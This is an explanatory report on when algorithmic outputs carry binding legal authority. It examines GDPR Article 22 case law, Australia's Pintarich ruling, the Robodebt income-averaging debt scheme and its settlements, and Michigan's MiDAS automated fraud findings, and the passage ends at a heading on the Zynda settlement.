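# When algorithms have had binding authority: cases from welfare, markets, blockchains and aviation

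## What makes an algorithm's output binding

Governments and companies use computer programs to calculate benefits, look for fraud, rate borrowers and stop trading on exchanges. In most of these settings the output is advice, but in some it is the final decision. The difference has little to do with how sophisticated the program is. A few lines of arithmetic can set the amount someone owes, while a large statistical model may only give a judge a score to consider.

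An algorithm has binding authority if the people handling a case may not set its output aside and that output takes effect unless someone later overturns it. In an automated parking system, for example, a camera reads a number plate, a program finds no payment on record, and the city's system posts a fine to the owner. The owner owes the money unless an adjudicator later cancels the fine, and the clerk who answers the telephone has no power to drop it. An algorithm's authority is advisory if its output has no effect until a person who is free to reject it adopts it. An example is a risk score in a criminal court, where a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge reads the estimate before ruling on bail but may disregard it.

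Many systems fall between the fine and the score. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee listed roles for them that range from making a decision, through interim assessments and recommendations, to guiding an official through the facts and the law. The list also includes automating part of the fact-finding. An official who must accept a program's finding of fact may have very little left to decide, even if the official signs the result.

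To place a system, then, one needs to know what the rules allow staff to do with the output and also what staff can do in practice. A judge with a few minutes for each hearing, no other information about the defendant, and a duty to give written reasons only when departing from the score has an advisory tool on paper and something close to a binding one in court. The opposite happens too. A city may never collect the fines its cameras issue. A caseworker who re-enters a client's answers until the program produces the "right" number of care hours has found a way around an output that the rules make final. (Whether the power to depart from an output improves decisions is a separate question from whether staff have it.)

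### Where the authority comes from

The clearest source of binding authority is a deeming provision, a law that treats a computer program's output as the decision of a named official. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, analysed 35 Australian federal statutes and found that most use the same two-part section. The first part lets an official arrange for programs to make any decision the official could make. The second part treats the program's decision as the official's own. In the child support law, for example, it "is taken to be a decision made by the Registrar". Social security law has had such a section since 2001. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, in fields that include migration, biosecurity and veterans' entitlements.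 Jobberns and Guihot found that most of the amendments had passed with little or no debate, often inside long bills on other subjects. The sections also cover decisions that call for discretion, although the government's own Administrative Review Council had advised in 2004 that computers should make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. Because the output counts in law as an official's decision, the person affected has a decision to challenge, but no official needs to look at the case first.

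An agency can get much the same effect without such a law if its system sends a letter, collection begins once the due date passes, and nobody has the job of checking the result first. The Attorney-General's Department saw no need for legislation to automate general office functions, such as allocating ministerial correspondence. But Jobberns and Guihot note that the law must authorise an automated system that makes all or part of a decision under a statute. Without that authority, the system's outputs still bind people in practice, and a court may later find them invalid, perhaps years after people have paid.

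In other cases, an official signs each decision, but a regulation or internal manual forbids any departure from the computed result. For example, a nurse might visit a disabled person at home and fill in a questionnaire, which a program converts into weekly hours of care. The nurse may think the hours are far too low but have no authority to change them. If a statute gives the official discretion, a manual that takes it away is open to legal challenge. One of the risks of automation that the Attorney-General's Department lists is the inflexible use of preset criteria where the merits of the individual case should count.

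Markets and aviation rely on rules that a regulator has approved or written. Stock exchanges operate circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees such rules, and brokers accept them when they join an exchange. Aviation authorities require pilots to follow certain collision warnings, so a human carries out the output but has very little room to refuse. These rules directly bind mostly professionals who know them in advance, which is rarely true of people who receive welfare debt letters.

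A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. The computers that maintain the blockchain each run the program and record the same result. That record is the transfer, so no official has to carry it out. Nobody can set the result aside unless the program's developers built in a power to do so or enough participants agree to change the blockchain's rules. A judge can order a person to give money back, but the order has no effect on the program.

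### How law tests whether a machine has decided

The best-known legal test is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their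 view and contest the decision.

SCHUFA supplies its business customers with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions, which amounted to claiming that its role was purely advisory.

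The CJEU disagreed. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges took "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. On the third, they relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse it "in almost all cases". So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency's calculation is itself the automated decision. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant. The bank would have to, but it generally does not have the information.

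The judges examined the score rather than the bank's refusal, so they avoided having to ask whether a bank employee's part in the refusal kept it from being "solely" automated. The resulting test depends on what other people do. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for commentary on constitutional law, pointed out that the score became a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". On this reasoning, the same score could be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. The CJEU also left it to the German court to determine whether Germany's statute on scoring could authorise the practice.

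In February 2025, the same court ruled in another credit-scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that a person can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

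Legislators have meanwhile been reconsidering the rule itself. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and such decisions are generally lawful with safeguards unless they draw on sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states also seem to have been unpersuaded. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise text among them appeared to drop the changes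 to Article 22's structure. The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes its provisions on personal data, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that talks on a final text could not yet begin because the European Parliament had no position.

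German administrative law limits automation according to the kind of decision, whereas Article 22 does so according to the decision's effect on the person. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (a choice about what to do once the facts are clear) nor a margin of assessment (room to judge how an open-ended legal term applies). Australia's Administrative Review Council gave similar advice in 2004, but Australian drafters did not follow it. Section 24 of the German act requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Section 35a's limits do not apply to German tax and social security offices, whose separate codes allow full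 automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it.

All of these rules assume that people can tell when a decision has been made. The Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) was about whether one had been. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the case, Mr Celantano, spoke to Pintarich, keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and did not read the resulting letter, which the system sent on December 8, 2014. In it the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January and described the sum as "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich borrowed money from his bank, which relied on the letter, and paid on time. Celantano later testified that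 the wording on interest should not have been there, and that he had made no decision about the interest because he believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive so much. In May 2016 the office waived only part of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already used up the power to waive.

Two of the three appeal judges accepted his reading of the letter but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive requires both a conclusion on the request and an overt act that expresses it. The letter was an overt act, but nobody had reached a conclusion. The judges conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought that a letter without a conclusion behind it was unlikely to arise often.

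Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the right questions were whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, then signed and sent it without noticing a typist's mistake, it would still have been a decision, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He doubted that the problem would stay rare. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind reaches a conclusion before a decision is issued was perhaps "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The Tax Institute (2018) recorded that the High Court refused permission for a further appeal that October, so the majority's ruling stands.

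*Pintarich* is a narrower precedent than it may look, because the system filled in a form letter and did not apply tax law to anyone's facts, and the majority allowed that their general statement of what a decision involves might not suit every issue. Where a statute deems a computer's output to be an official's decision, the missing mental process should not matter. Without such a provision, the majority's reasoning lets an agency disown an output that favours a citizen. It also seems to let someone who receives an automated demand argue that nobody decided they owed the money. Kerr's approach would hold agencies to what they send, which is probably the better rule for people who must plan around official letters.

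### Override, appeal and reversal

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to any of several powers, and the differences matter when an output is wrong. An override lets the person handling a case replace the result before or as it takes effect. For example, a clerk who sees that a car belongs to an ambulance crew can stop the fine. An appeal is a request to another body to change a decision that has already taken effect. To appeal, the car's owner has to know about the fine, understand the grounds for it and meet a deadline, and may have to pay in the meantime. The human intervention that Article 22 guarantees can come before or after the decision takes effect, and it works as an override only if it comes before.

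Reversal means undoing a decision and, as far as possible, its consequences. Winning an appeal does not always achieve that. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's score, but erasing a score does not grant a loan. In *Pintarich* the letter had also affected the bank, which, as Justice Kerr noted, might not have lent the money without it. A program that makes an error on one person's records will make the same error on all records with the same features, but an appeal usually corrects only one case. Reversing the others takes a collective lawsuit, a new law, or an agency willing to search its own files.

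Three questions therefore apply to every case. Who gave the output its authority, and by what act? How could the people affected contest an error, and did they know enough to try? Who could reverse the result, for one person or for all of them, and how much of the damage could they still undo?

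## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid most benefits through its service Centrelink, designed and ran the system. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. A program compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with their tax records, and a mismatch could lead to a debt notice that no official had checked. Justice Murphy said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment on a later class action, that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

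### From tax record to debt notice

Working-age benefits in Australia fall as the recipient's earnings rise. The law applied the income test to each fortnight separately, so a person with irregular work could be entitled to the full payment in one fortnight and nothing in the next. Recipients therefore had to report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office held earnings totals reported by employers, often for a whole year, which did not show how much a person had earned in each fortnight.

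The system matched the two sets of records, spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered (known as income averaging), and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figures suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter in which the department pointed out the mismatch and asked the person to confirm or update their earnings by a certain date. If the person did not do so, the department would rely on the tax data, which might lead to a debt.

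To explain a mismatch, people needed payslips or bank statements from the time. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might have to find records of a casual job from five or six years earlier. Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty doing so. If a person sent nothing, or not enough, the system treated the averaged figures, rather than the person's own reports, as correct. It recalculated the benefit from them and issued a notice of the sum owed, with information about rights of review.

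If the person did not pay, the department could deduct money from later benefits, take tax refunds, recover money from a bank account or go to court. It could also add a penalty, and it used private debt collectors. According to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), more than a million current and former recipients were sent letters. Some received four to ten follow-up letters.

The role of staff in this work changed over time. Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, according to extracts from the official inquiry in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers still handled the cases in the first phase, in 2015. In July 2016 the department launched an online version, the Online Compliance Intervention, in which recipients entered their past earnings on a website and the program calculated the debt and issued the notice. The Commonwealth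 Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* says this version automated much of the investigation. The inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying recipients at this stage, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

Staff still dealt with callers, carried out internal reviews on request, and pursued unpaid debts. But nobody had the job of checking a debt before the notice went out, so in practice only the recipient had a chance to stop it.

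By the end of 2016 the system had attracted heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. It later ran two revised versions, listed in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* as Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. Staff were more involved in these, but the department still used averages where people did not supply records.

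### How an average becomes a debt

Suppose a single person with no children works for half of the 2014–15 financial year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights, the person receives Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time, and truthfully reports no earnings. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

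Newstart's income test ignored the first A$100 of income in a fortnight. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$100 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduced the payment by A$75 (half of A$150) plus A$450 (60 percent of A$750), or A$525. The full payment was a little over A$515, leaving aside small supplements, so a person with that income received nothing.

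| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | about A$515 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | about A$515 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$0 |

On the averaged figures, the person was not entitled to any of the 13 payments and owes about A$6,700, but on the true figures they owe nothing. Both calculations use the correct yearly total and differ only in when the income was earned. The debt would not have appeared if the employer had reported the job's exact start and end dates to the tax office and the system had averaged the income over only the 13 fortnights of work. The method fails when the tax record covers a longer period than the work did, or when someone's hours vary during the period of work.

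Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone on Newstart who earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each of those fortnights. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit. But because the department was using averages to look for overpayments, errors against the recipient led to letters, while errors in the recipient's favour could only hide a debt.

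People on benefits are especially likely to have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuited to students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. A student who worked full time until February and then began a course would have had some of those wages counted against the months of study. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady incomes. (Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar calculation with quarterly earnings.)

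### Power to decide, but no proof of a debt

The government did have a law that allowed a computer to make decisions. Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, one of Australia's many deeming provisions, treated those decisions as the secretary's, the secretary being the head of the responsible department.

A separate law, the Social Security Act 1991, determined when someone owed money. A debt arose only if the person had received a payment to which they were not entitled, and entitlement depended on what they had earned in the fortnight. A program deciding in the secretary's place therefore needed evidence of those earnings, just as the secretary would have. In 2021, Murphy made court declarations that a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

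An average could therefore support a debt if, for example, an employment contract showed a fixed salary. An officer who calculated the same average by hand, with no other evidence, would have had no better legal basis than the program. The automation was probably lawful in itself, but it allowed the department to repeat an unlawful step hundreds of thousands of times.

Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof, as Carney writes. Whoever claims that a debt exists must normally produce evidence for it, but under Robodebt the department made an assumption and the recipient had to disprove it. The 1999 Act gave the department a general power to obtain information, which it could have used to ask employers for payroll records, but it left that work to recipients. It then treated silence as confirmation, although a person might not have replied because they had moved house, were ill, or had thrown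 away their payslips years before. In some internal legal advice, government lawyers seem to have assumed that a debt calculated from averages meant the person had failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty. The inquiry called that "an extraordinary assumption", in an extract reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the inquiry's account of what followed. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers that, according to Social Services, the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the plan and consider the necessary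 changes to the law. By March 3, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was required. It also falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this one measure.

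Ministers authorised a plan to recover overpayments, and Parliament had authorised computers to make decisions, but neither had approved the rule the program applied. If the government had asked Parliament to change the income test, members could have debated whether averages were a fair way to measure what people were owed.

### Why individual wins did not stop the scheme

A person who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, the law professor who wrote the 2026 article, was a tribunal member and repeatedly ruled that the debts had no legal basis. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reported his findings that recipients were not responsible for producing payslips to avoid a debt and that averaging was not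 strong enough evidence. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 30, 2017 that rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt.

Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The rulings came from the first level of the tribunal, which did not publish them. If either department had appealed to the second level, the case would have become public and might eventually have reached a court. Carney testified that Human Services usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, yet it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful. An appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk instead of a single debt.

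The department also "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions, according to the inquiry's findings, quoted by The Canberra Times in *Like reading your own obituary*. It did so although section 8 of the 1999 Act requires the secretary to consider the need to apply policy lawfully and with "due regard to relevant decisions" of the tribunal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme, as The New Daily reported in *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). People who stopped at an internal review were therefore unlikely to benefit from the tribunal's decisions in other cases.

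Most people never got a tribunal ruling. The scheme eventually produced unlawful debts for about 433,000 people, so the 29 rulings amount to roughly one for every 15,000 of them. To appeal, a person had to suspect that the government's calculation was wrong. Murphy described many recipients as marginalised or vulnerable, and poorly placed to understand or challenge the basis of a debt. He thought much of the hardship would have been avoided if the government had either followed the tribunal's rulings or appealed against them.

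The Ombudsman was better placed to examine the system as a whole, and investigated it in early 2017. In April he concluded that it complied with legal and policy requirements. The department resumed the scheme and used his report to defend it. Clarke and colleagues point out that the investigation was narrow, although it led to corrections of some smaller faults.

The Ombudsman had also been misled. Social Services gave him the 2014 legal advice together with newer advice from 2017, and falsely told him that the plan had changed since the first. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, reports that the inquiry found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. The inquiry also criticised the Ombudsman's office. Clarke and colleagues quote its conclusion that there was a reasonable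 perception that the office had let Human Services influence the report's content.

In 2018, the secretary of Human Services raised concerns about the legality of averaging with the department's chief lawyer, but the practice continued for more than a year. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court cases, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The inquiry later recommended that both departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft.

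By then, Deanna Amato had brought a case in the Federal Court, which the government could not confine to the tribunal. She was challenging a debt based wholly or partly on averaged tax data. On November 27, 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to a court declaration that its demand was not valid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the amount claimed. Carney calls such a decision legally "irrational", meaning that no evidence supports it.

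The government conceded *Amato*, so the court never ruled after full argument, and its declaration covered only one debt. But the reasoning plainly applied to any debt based only on averages, and the concession was public. That same month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The effect of the case is hard to separate from that of the Solicitor-General's advice, which had already made the scheme difficult to defend. The law firm Gordon Legal had also filed a class action on November 19, so the government faced a claim on behalf of everyone affected.

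### Cancelling debts and compensating people

On May 29, 2020, the government announced that it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and related interest and fees. It also cancelled debts on which people had not yet paid anything. By Murphy's figures, it withdrew about A$1.763 billion in debts, of which it had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It had refunded A$707.9 million of that by the time the class action settled. No court had ordered it to cancel the debts of people who had never sued. The refunds required a large programme to search the department's files for debts based on averages, which recipients could not easily have identified themselves.

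Carney gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. The gap probably reflects different ways of counting, since many people who received a letter supplied payslips and had their debts calculated from those. Even the lower figures do not show how many people owed nothing. In the class action, the government argued that some people had been overpaid, even though averaging could not prove it, and that it could keep their money. Some no doubt had been overpaid, but the department had never established which ones.

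The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Since it was already refunding the debts, the money was mostly a substitute for interest. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 class members received nothing, largely because their debts were based on records they had provided. People whose debts the government had cancelled before collecting any money also received no payment. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

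A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) in August 2022, with powers to compel evidence. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, delivered her report on July 7, 2023. She found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. She described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, which APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes, she wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and wrote that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other bodies had done little to hinder it. Her 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and the publication of important first-level tribunal rulings.

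Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 the commission published its finding that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former secretary of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not strong enough.

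The Royal Commission had more effect on compensation. It published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not had in 2021. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their conduct and the harm it might cause. In September 2024, two class members sought permission to appeal against the first settlement. A year later, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further A$475 million in compensation, which she said would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Including legal and administrative costs, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million.

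Beach approved the agreement on June 23, 2026, and set aside the approval of the earlier one. People can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, without proving any loss, if the government collected money from them on averaged debts. If it collected nothing, or no more than a later recalculation showed they owed, they can receive A$1,000 but must show that the debt harmed them. Either group can instead submit evidence for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and further sums for financial losses. As under the earlier agreement, people whose debts rested only on records they had supplied receive nothing.

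About 125,000 people have registered for compensation, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. If the scheme pays out everything left after A$35 million goes to the company that helped fund the case, they would receive an average of about A$3,500 each. In 2023, Clarke and colleagues estimated the net cost of Robodebt at about A$3 billion. The government had originally hoped the scheme would save A$1.7 billion.

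Unlike the first settlement, the new one also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. He expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averages as its sole proof of a debt.

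## Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find that tens of thousands of people had committed unemployment fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS compared records and produced debts, but it also recorded that people had meant to deceive the state, a finding that could multiply what they owed by five. According to *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, in the magazine Undark, the contract to build MiDAS was worth more than $47 million, and at about the same time the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

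### From a mismatch to seized wages

A 2020 ruling in a later lawsuit, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process in detail. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and when it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. Many had stopped receiving benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts on the agency's website. Others had moved.

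The form cited a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" but did not state what the agency suspected. It listed the penalties for intentional false statements without warning that silence would count as one. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional. Judge David Lawson, who wrote the ruling, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules, and could not determine what anyone had intended. It usually issued its findings at night.

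The system then sent out three documents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. Another, with the same title and form number, stated that the person had misled the agency or concealed information. The third demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and then began intercepting state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages, requiring the person's employer to send it part of each pay cheque.

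Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, received benefits in the first half of 2013. A former employer claimed that she had quit her job, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and notified her by email to check the account. Cahoo, who was no longer claiming benefits, did not respond, and she later admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. It reconsidered her case in 2017, after she had filed for bankruptcy.

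Some mismatches came from "income spreading", the same arithmetic as Robodebt's averaging. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. According to Undark, the agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was unemployed. In another case, the agency concluded that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties.

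State law at the time gave the agency six years to make a fraud finding, and the agency used MiDAS to search old claims as well as current ones. Some of the affected claims dated from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Searching old claims made the short deadlines harder to meet, since people had to explain jobs and payments from years before. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reported that an early count of about 27,000 fraud findings was five times the usual number.

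### Who gave the system its authority

Unlike Australia, which had a law that let computers make welfare decisions, Michigan required its agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. In the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), Lawson thought it obvious that MiDAS was not such a representative. The penalties applied only to people who had intentionally made a false statement or concealed something important, so a mistake on a form was not enough. Federal law required states to provide an opportunity for a fair hearing as a condition of receiving money to run unemployment insurance, and federal rules required agency employees to find the facts and decide eligibility.

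Michigan's legislature had set the penalties, and in 2011 it passed a bill that included money for software to detect fraud. The software's power to decide that someone had committed fraud came from the agency's own request for proposals, in which the agency asked bidders to build a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue decisions when a claimant or employer had not replied.

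The agency wrote the logic trees. FAST Enterprises, a software company, adapted its commercial product to run them and agreed to develop templates for the questionnaires and notices. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had also helped word them. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped draft the request for proposals and then managed the project.

CSG's advice was more cautious in some respects than the resulting system. It proposed a clearer questionnaire and wanted MiDAS to recommend decisions that an examiner would review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so rejecting a recommendation would have taken more work than accepting it. But CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh, and it recommended spreading income where neither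 the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. The agency adopted income spreading but not the clearer questionnaire, and let MiDAS issue findings without an examiner's review. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the fraud rules because fraud findings needed substantial evidence.

In some cases an employee made the finding, using the same logic trees. FAST and CSG argued that automated decisions had not harmed the people suing them, because staff had worked on most of their cases. Lawson replied that both employees and MiDAS had found fraud because a questionnaire went unanswered, and that the rules required that finding. An employee who had to apply that rule could not override it.

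### What the 93 percent figure measures

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, including in cases involving only late filing or registration. The next month a federal official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations, but in November the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had violated the regulations.

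Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the agency to re-examine its old findings. The first results, made public in December 2016, showed that the agency had reversed 93 percent of about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then extended the review to cases with some staff involvement and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The reversal counts below are calculated from the percentages in that publication.

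| How the agency first decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The 93 percent figure therefore comes from an early batch of computer-only cases, and the final rate for that category was lower. The agency did not explain why the category had grown from about 22,000 cases to 40,195. If the larger number includes the early batch, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining cases. The final review also left out 4,955 fraud cases that had been through appeals.

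The figure also does not mean that 93 percent of these people owed nothing. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. That account deserves some caution, because the agency was judging its own work and often lacked the evidence to establish an overpayment. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases with staff involvement, it attributed 72 percent of reversals to wages averaged over a quarter. It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often could not obtain. These reversals therefore do not show whether a person had been overpaid.

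Investigators may well have caught some errors, but the gap between 85 and 44 percent probably also reflects differences in the cases that the system referred to them. Even with investigators involved, the process was unreliable, since the agency later withdrew 44 percent of the resulting accusations.

The 93 percent figure was also misattributed in court. The plaintiffs in Cahoo's lawsuit attributed it to the state's Auditor General, and a federal appeals court repeated this in 2019. Their lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced the report in question, and the figure had in fact come from news articles. The auditor had published a different statistic, which The Hill reported. Of the computer's fraud findings that people appealed, judges upheld 8 percent and reversed or dismissed 64 percent. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so this is not an error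 rate for all findings either.

### Missed appeals and the Zynda settlement

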